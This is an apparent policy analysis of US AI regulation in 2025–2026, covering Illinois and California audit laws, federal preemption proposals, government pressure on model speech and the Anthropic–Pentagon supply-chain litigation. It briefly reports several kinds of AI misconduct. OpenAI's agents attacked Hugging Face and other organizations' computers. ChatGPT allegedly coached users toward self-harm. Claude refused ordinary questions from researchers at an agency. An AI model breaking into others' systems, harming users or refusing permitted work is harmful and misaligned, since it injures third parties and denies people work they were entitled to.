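The incidents of 2026 cannot explain the first audit law, because Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Only five legislators across both chambers, all Republican senators, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. The California bills are older. FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* records that McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 and that the Senate passed it 31–7 in January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyzes an April 2025 version of the auditor bill.

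These dates also weaken the claim that SB 53 caused the audit proposals. SB 1047 had already required audits, as had early versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. McNerney said SB 813 enacted one of the main recommendations of the governor's working group, whose report had also shaped SB 53. Supporters of regulation wanted audits from the start, failed to keep them in the 2025 bills, and secured them in Illinois in 2026.

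The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, was one of SB 53's sponsors, and its co-founder Thomas Woodside was urging California to enact much stronger measures by November 2026. A critic can cite this as evidence that SB 53 was a first step toward stricter laws, but the coalition's ambitions don't show that passing SB 53 made those laws more likely.

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 is better evidence that transparency opened the way. The audit needs a safety framework to check, and SB 53 had already made the largest developers write and publish one. When Illinois asked for a similar framework, those companies had done most of the work, so the audit was the main extra cost. As in Volokh's camera example, the first step made the next one less expensive. SB 53 also gave Illinois legislators tested language and examples of companies that had kept operating under such a law. It probably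 made SB 315 easier to pass, though Illinois could have enacted disclosure and audits together without California's example.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405 and asked for further proposals. He released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They call for binding state standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

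CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further changes, including licenses for auditors and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. Officials might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting them choose their own. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

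The Government Operations Agency, which will run the voluntary verification system under SB 813, wrote the recommendations in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. The recommendations would make the use of verification organizations compulsory. If the legislature agrees, California will have moved from disclosure to voluntary audits, and then to mandatory audits and a power to halt models, partly by using agencies and definitions from the earlier laws. The break-ins would still be the more likely reason for the change's speed, since Newsom asked for the proposals only after they happened.

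These proposals have no legal force yet, and even under the plan a developer could ask a court to suspend a shutdown order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027.

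### The companies that supported the later laws

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most affected, supported SB 315. Gizmodo reported that they also backed SB 813 and AB 1405. OpenAI supported the final RAISE Act as well. A slippery slope normally leads to an outcome that those affected did not want, but these developers had asked for audits, so it is hard to say that hostile legislators imposed them.

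Their support does not prove that they would have chosen these laws freely, since a company may endorse a bill it expects to pass in order to have a say in the details. OpenAI also had a strategy it called "reverse federalism", which was to encourage states to pass compatible laws that could become the basis for a national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had already created essentially a national framework. A company that operates in every state can comply with three similar laws more easily than with the fifty different ones McCune feared.

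The companies' support also had limits. The website anintent relays a report that OpenAI had earlier backed another Illinois bill, which would have shielded labs from liability for catastrophic harm. Audits advanced in 2026 with the largest developers' help and a liability statute did not, partly because the cost of an audit is fairly predictable, while a jury's verdict after a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer. The trade associations that fought the audit provisions also spoke for other firms, although Illinois's revenue threshold exempts startups from the audits.

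## Federal preemption: would it erase state oversight of AI?

Supporters of state rules also made a slippery-slope claim. They feared that a federal override of state AI laws, usually presented as a pause, would leave nobody regulating AI companies, because Congress would cancel the states' rules and then fail to write its own. With the state rules gone, they argued, the industry would have little left to bargain for, and Congress could put the subject off indefinitely.

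Part of this claim described the bills' immediate effect. A statute that cancels state rules without replacing them leaves a gap from its first day. The rest was a forecast that the gap would last, and that an override presented as temporary or narrow would become permanent or broad.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the ban as covering laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that promoted the technology.

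Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress that month, calling it "irresponsible" to stop all state action while Congress failed to act. In June, 260 state legislators from all fifty states warned that the moratorium would keep them from responding to new problems. More than 140 advocacy groups argued that a company whose system caused foreseeable harm would answer to neither lawmakers nor the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the New York Times that without a federal plan, the moratorium would produce "the worst of both worlds", with the states unable to act and no national policy behind them.

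The critics were right about the moratorium's text. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) says it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, does not oppose federal legislation. But the advocacy groups overstated the moratorium's reach, since it spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud and negligence.

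The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the moratorium. Echoing the critics, she said Congress shouldn't block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates how firm the opposition was, because Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, also voted to strike it once it had clearly lost.

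### The case for one national standard

A company that offers the same model everywhere has to follow every state's rules at once. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports the concerns of Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Schruers said that states could define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws already require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He said small businesses would suffer most, and some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. He said the real question was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach", and that preemption wasn't an end in itself.

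CCIA's chief economist also estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It is mostly a growth forecast and offers little information about what companies spend on complying with fifty sets of rules.

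Dean Ball, the early critic of SB 1047, drafted a statute that would make the rules for developers national and leave states in charge of how people use AI. He reasoned that rules on design, training, testing and release place the largest burden on interstate commerce, particularly for startups and open-source projects. The distinction makes sense because a developer trains a model once for the whole country, while a hospital or an employer uses it in a particular state.

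Supporters of strict rules also have a reason to want a federal law. Bullock points out that Illinois's audit law has AI companies pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. He expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He also thinks SB 53 can't make a company say anything useful in its safety framework, and cites xAI's, which describes its precautions only in general terms. The Commerce Department, with rulemaking powers and far more staff, could set minimum standards.

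These are arguments for a good federal law, and they did little to justify the 2025 moratorium, which contained no such law. The patchwork complaint is also weaker for frontier developers, because the three state laws they face are very similar.

### The defense bill and Trump's order

Supporters tried again that autumn to enact preemption, this time through the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard in November, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress against it. Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected.

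On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in four ways:

- The Justice Department would set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state AI laws and deny those states part of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program, namely the funds left over after network construction.
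- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override state ones.
- The FTC would explain when the federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful output.

Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now". Days later he wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows that argument through the next year. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which EPIC said offered little protection.

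The FCC and FTC moved slowly. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed preemption by the FCC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The proposed statement would at most express the FTC's opinion on preemption, and a court would still have to agree with it.

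### xAI's suit against Colorado

The order's clearest result came in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it. The Justice Department intervened against the state, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", while Bullock describes it as friendlier to business.

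No court had ruled on the suits when Colorado rewrote its law. The administration got much of what it wanted without proving its legal theory, and a state that backs down before a ruling leaves no precedent to protect other states. But federal pressure wasn't the only reason for the rewrite. Polis had signed the original act with reservations, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025, before the task force existed. The rewrite left Colorado with an AI law, so even here federal pressure weakened state oversight without ending it.

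California's SB 53 stayed in force throughout, though someone may have challenged it. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling against a state AI law. Unlike Colorado's law, SB 53 applies to a handful of very large developers, some of which had supported it or similar laws elsewhere, and those differences matter for a lawsuit.

### Bills that died and bills that passed

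The strongest evidence of a chilling effect comes from Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286, which would have imposed transparency requirements on frontier developers and extra duties to protect children. A House committee approved it without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate, and Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

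The letter's timing and bluntness make federal pressure a likely cause of the bill's failure. If so, the pressure worked without a court ruling, statute or funding decision. The letter doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who in June chose him over a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

Other states kept passing AI laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, though few of those laws concern frontier models. The RAISE Act, Illinois's audit bill and California's two bills on auditors all became law between December 2025 and September 2026. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI bill, after CCIA had asked him to veto it. Virginia considered a full licensing system for auditors but enacted only a study of independent verification, though legislatures often narrow bills without federal pressure.

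The order therefore probably left Utah with one fewer law and helped weaken Colorado's, while the three states with frontier laws kept them. It may also have discouraged legislators from introducing bills, an effect that can't be measured by counting enacted laws.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a compromise on preemption. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan, of Massachusetts, agreed to join him after Anthropic announced a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they argued that AI would be governed one way or another and that Congress had to decide whether to build a clear national framework.

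The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would override any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means a developer's work on a model before deployment, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe to release. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI, and victims could sue under ordinary liability law. The override would end after three years. In return, large frontier developers would have federal duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the transparency and audit sections would also expire after three years, so the states would regain their powers just as the federal rules lapsed.

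The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override laws like Illinois's. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize", meaning replace with national rules that state attorneys general could enforce. It also names two other California laws that the draft would preempt in whole or part, on training data summaries and on watermarks for AI-generated media.

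Bullock expected courts to go further and consider what a state law does in practice as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, if a developer could comply with a chatbot law only by retraining its model, the law might count as regulating development. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace parts of Texas's AI law, which bans developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and Colorado's new act. He was unsure whether state child-safety laws for chatbots would survive.

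He was more concerned about laws that states had not yet written. He argued that the existing frontier laws were meant as foundations, and that an override would stop states from building on them in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks might be greater. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states also objected, warning in a letter that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

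Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded state protections away "for nothing in return". That was true of the 2025 moratorium, but this draft included safety duties that Bullock considered the best federal proposal so far. He still opposed the draft as written because he thought its override was too broad. His objection is stronger than Haworth's, since the new federal rules covered catastrophic risk while the override also applied to laws on other subjects.

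### The FRONTIER Act and Trahan's rewrite

The sponsors turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July with two more representatives from each party. The bill would override state law only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. They could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

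The clause is narrower than the June version, but it doesn't define "new", so a developer and a state could disagree about whether a law already in force would survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which suggests that the sponsors meant to displace existing laws. The ban also protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, not just frontier developers, and part of the incident-reporting category covers "safety or security incidents" without requiring any link to a catastrophe. A court could read those terms as barring a state from requiring the developer of a medical model to report dangerous errors.

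Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, raised a similar concern about patients and consumers. He also objected that the override would begin at once, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to set up. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, and the auditors would still have to apply, hire staff and start work. His objection, that auditing would lapse for a few years, is a narrower version of the 2025 warning about a ten-year gap in all AI law.

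Carson's other objection supports the fear that temporary overrides don't stay temporary. The override in the June draft would have ended after three years, while the one in the July bill had no end date.

The bill would also block California's November proposal to require outside verification of frontier models, which falls under the second forbidden subject. The proposed power to order an emergency shutdown doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

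On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with what she called "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more than the federal law. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The full text wasn't out by the end of November, and much depends on who decides whether a state law is "more protective". That could be hard to judge if a state required faster incident reports but no audits. Industry would lose most of what it wanted from preemption, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

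### From no replacement to a federal floor

The proposals changed a great deal in eighteen months:

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | Ten years, then five in a failed compromise | Essentially none |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Transparency, incident reports and audits |
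| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties in three areas of catastrophic risk | No end date | The same, plus emergency powers |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Full text not yet published | Broader incident reporting and new audit duties |

Apart from the missing end date, successive House preemption proposals took less from the states or gave them more in return, the opposite of what a slippery slope would produce. The Senate draft on unsafe models also pairs its override of state law with new federal duties. No preemption statute has passed, so the outcome that the attorneys general feared in 2025 could not have occurred.

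Their warning about the moratorium was still sound. Had Congress enacted it, California could not have enforced SB 53, and Illinois would have had little reason to pass an audit law it couldn't use. The bill did not require Congress to replace state rules with federal ones. It is harder to say whether Congress would have gone ten years without passing any, because the hacking incidents of 2026 would have put it under pressure to act anyway.

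The warning probably helped prevent what it predicted, as Volokh thought slippery-slope warnings sometimes do. Blackburn repeated it when she moved to strike the moratorium, and after that loss Obernolte needed the support of a Democrat, who required a set of federal safety rules in return. But those who gave the warning describe the 2026 bills poorly when they repeat it unchanged, because these bills would replace the state laws with real duties. The dispute is now over how many other laws the bills would preempt, how soon the federal auditors would be ready, and whether a state could later go further.

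## Would safety rules become government control of what models say?

While most critics of frontier AI laws worried about who could build, publish or sell a model, some worried more about what the model could say. They expected a government with power over dangerous models to start treating opinions, jokes and unwelcome facts as dangerous.

### From catastrophes to satire

In December 2024 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee made the broadest accusation, in a report titled *Censorship's Next Frontier: The Federal Government's Attempt to Control Artificial Intelligence to Suppress Free Speech*. The staff argued that the Biden administration had pressed developers to build its views about misinformation and bias into their models. They urged Congress to avoid AI regulation that would give officials power to coerce companies.

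That month, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said Biden officials had told him in meetings that spring that the government intended to control AI completely. By his account, they said two or three large companies would build it in close cooperation with the state and that there was no point in funding AI startups. He thought political control of AI would be a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media. No record of the meetings is public, so his account is hard to check. The fear of political control still makes sense, because officials can pressure a few companies more easily than hundreds.

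The most concrete version of this prediction appeared in a 2024 online argument about SB 1047. One commenter imagined Governor Newsom seeing a satirical image on X and phoning the attorney general to demand that the state shut down Grok, xAI's chatbot. In this scenario, the attorney general objects that the bill covers only catastrophic harm, and Newsom answers, "What could be more catastrophic!" The commenter pointed to a clause on "other grave harms to public safety and security" and expected California's courts to read it in whatever way was politically convenient.

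Another participant replied that the bill defined critical harm specifically, and offered to bet that the courts would follow the text. The commenter then proposed a much weaker prediction, that the bill's regulator would publish best-practice guidance mentioning "misinformation" or "deceptive imagery". Someone pointed out that such guidance is very different from a judge holding a company liable.

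Direct government control of what models say was implausible, because the final bill limited "other grave harms" to those comparable in severity to the catastrophes it named. Indirect pressure was more realistic. A company that had to consider official guidance might train its model to refuse jokes about politicians to avoid trouble, and no court would review that decision.

### Have safety laws reached lawful answers?

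There is no public record of anyone using a frontier safety law against a model's lawful opinions or answers. The record is short, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. But SB 53 would also be poorly suited to controlling what models say, because its duties concern catastrophic risk, and its definition of that risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere.

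California's November lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't fit the prediction either. Bonta is suing over what the company's agents did to other organizations' computers and what OpenAI told the public about safety. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October do object to what a chatbot said. According to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, they allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The Associated Press reports that they also accuse it of giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. These cases could make developers more cautious about what their models discuss, but the states' complaints are about harm to users, not political views.

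The commenter was right that California officials wanted to act against political satire. In July 2024 Newsom criticized an altered video of Kamala Harris that Musk had shared, and in September he signed laws against deceptive election content. The video's maker, who called it a parody, sued. A federal judge blocked one of the laws within weeks and struck down two in August 2025. In January 2026 Newsom called for an investigation of Grok, and Bonta opened one, but it concerned the sexualized images that also prompted the EU's new ban. The state didn't need a frontier safety law in either case.

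Europe's rules come closer to regulating speech. The EU's Code of Practice lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. A future official could read that phrase broadly enough to cover a persuasive political argument. So far the Commission's formal requests have concerned other subjects.

### Purchasing rules, truthful outputs and bias audits

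On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favor.

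The order binds federal agencies, and developers through their contracts with those agencies. A vendor that breaks the principles and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal. A developer with no federal customers has no obligations under the order, which says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that mostly requires paperwork from vendors, including an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

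A government may choose which products it buys, but its purchasing rules could also change the answers the public gets, because developers may find it expensive to maintain a separate model for officials. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government can't use funding conditions to control what a recipient says outside the funded program. A developer might cite that ruling if an agency demanded changes to its public model.

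Trump's December 2025 order included an instruction to the FTC about state laws that change a model's "truthful outputs". The instruction placed no duty on developers. But to apply the theory behind it, officials would have to decide which answers were truthful, and another administration could use the same theory against a model whose answers it considers slanted.

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, a Republican, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded documents and suggested that the answers might count as deceptive business practices. This is the closest real case to the Grok scenario, because an official threatened companies over an opinion. Bailey relied on ordinary consumer protection law, and he doesn't appear to have sued.

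Senator Blackburn's draft of a national AI law, released in March 2026, would go further than the purchasing order. It would require outside audits of high-risk AI systems for bias, including bias based on political affiliation, and it would bind private companies whether or not they sold anything to the government. Someone would have to define political neutrality, and a company that failed an audit would have good reason to change its model's answers. The draft has not become law.

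### Anthropic's two limits

The government's harshest action against a model maker arose from a contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

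Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these policy limits. While the limits were in place, the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and lethal weapons. Amodei argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

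In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, under a heading that rejected "utopian idealism". On 24 February he told Amodei in person that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from defense systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

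As Lin later observed, the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. The second threat would also have gone far beyond Biden's use of the same Act, which only required companies to hand over information. Hegseth never carried it out, so no court has decided whether the Act lets the government dictate a model's terms of use.

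Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the requested access. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. He accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

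The formal paperwork followed on 3 March and was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

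### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the same kind of risk from "any person".

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation under section 4713. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war.

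Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August:

- On free speech, she held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public.
- On due process, she held that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government excluded it.
- On administrative law, she held that the designation didn't meet section 3252's definition, broke required procedures and was arbitrary. She added that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

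The speech claim depended on the government's motive. The government argued that Anthropic had promoted AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. It said the result would have been the same if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin disagreed because the limits had caused no recorded security concern for two years, and because talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute became public. Trump's and Hegseth's posts also attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology.

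Her answer is convincing for the broadest measures. A fear of sabotage doesn't explain why a defense contractor should stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work, or why agencies with no military role had to drop it within days. Anthropic also rebutted Michael's technical claim by showing that it could neither reach nor change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government stopped defending that part of the memo.

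Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed the speech claim against several agencies that had taken no part. The Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else. She also did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, so her ruling is about retaliation for a company's public statements and doesn't settle whether the government may tell a developer what its model should answer.

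At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. Lin saw that answer as a sign of the "slippery slope ahead" if officials could punish dissent in the name of national security merely by claiming a loss of trust.

The next day, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that national security should not end judicial review, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to choose another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with, but a weaker reason to label the original supplier a security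 risk.

The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, but found no such requirement in section 4713, so it was enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required malice. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

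The two rulings interpret the statutes in compatible ways, but they conflict on the reason for the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy, and thought the company's refusal of a contract term had prompted the decision. Lin had found retaliation on the same facts.

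The appeals ruling also brings the dispute closer to what models say, because the majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at an agency. According to Lin's judgment, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Even so, a model's refusals now count as evidence that its maker is a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer that wants defense work therefore has a reason to train its model to refuse less.

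At the start of December 2026, Lin's permanent injunction still blocked the government-wide ban and the section 3252 designation. Anthropic had lost its challenge to the section 4713 designation, which remained in force, but only for Pentagon contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

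Michael was still defending the designation on television on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms of service kept the Pentagon from doing what it needed. That explanation is about the contract rather than the company's opinions, which helps the government's case. But OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI's limits are as firm as Anthropic's, the terms alone don't explain why the Pentagon punished only Anthropic. Amodei doubted that they were as firm, and called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March.

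### Who used which powers

Government pressure on what AI companies and their models say grew after 2024, as the critics predicted, but it didn't come from the laws they opposed. Officials used purchasing rules, consumer protection law and a 2018 procurement statute, and they threatened to use a law from 1950. None of these depended on a safety framework, an incident report or a compute threshold.

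Most of the pressure also came from opponents of safety regulation. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement and told his administration to fight state AI laws. The main target of his pressure was Anthropic, which had supported such laws, and in the leaked memo Amodei listed that support among the reasons the Pentagon disfavored the company. Blackburn is a partial exception, since she helped defeat the moratorium on state laws.

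The critics' best reply is that all this proves their point, because officials use whatever powers they have and a law written for one administration will soon be enforced by another. If a government can turn a procurement statute against a company it dislikes, it could do the same with a power to halt dangerous models. Some critics of safety laws have applied this principle consistently. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Cato Institute, the trade group TechNet and Dean Ball among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

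This reply is much stronger against some safety laws than others. A disclosure law like SB 53 can't delay a release, so it adds little to the powers officials already have. Defeating such a law would not have protected Anthropic, because Hegseth didn't need one. Anyone persuaded by the argument should also want tighter limits on the Defense Production Act and section 4713.

A power to halt models is hard to defend against this reply. Michael justified excluding the company in a memo of only four pages that contained a basic error about how Claude works, and an official could write a similar memo about an "imminent catastrophic risk". Supporters of such a power usually answer that the law can require notice and evidence first. But Section 4713 already required notice and a chance to respond. The Pentagon skipped both, and the appeals court held that the omission was harmless.

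## June 2026: the government forces a frontier model off the market

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut off its two newest models for every customer, three days after releasing them, because the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using them. Ten days earlier Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Critics of safety laws had predicted since 2023 that the government would end up deciding which models the public could have. The shutdown was the closest the United States had come to that outcome, and it happened under a president who opposed such laws.

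### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but pulled it at the last minute, when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). He said he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other industry leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

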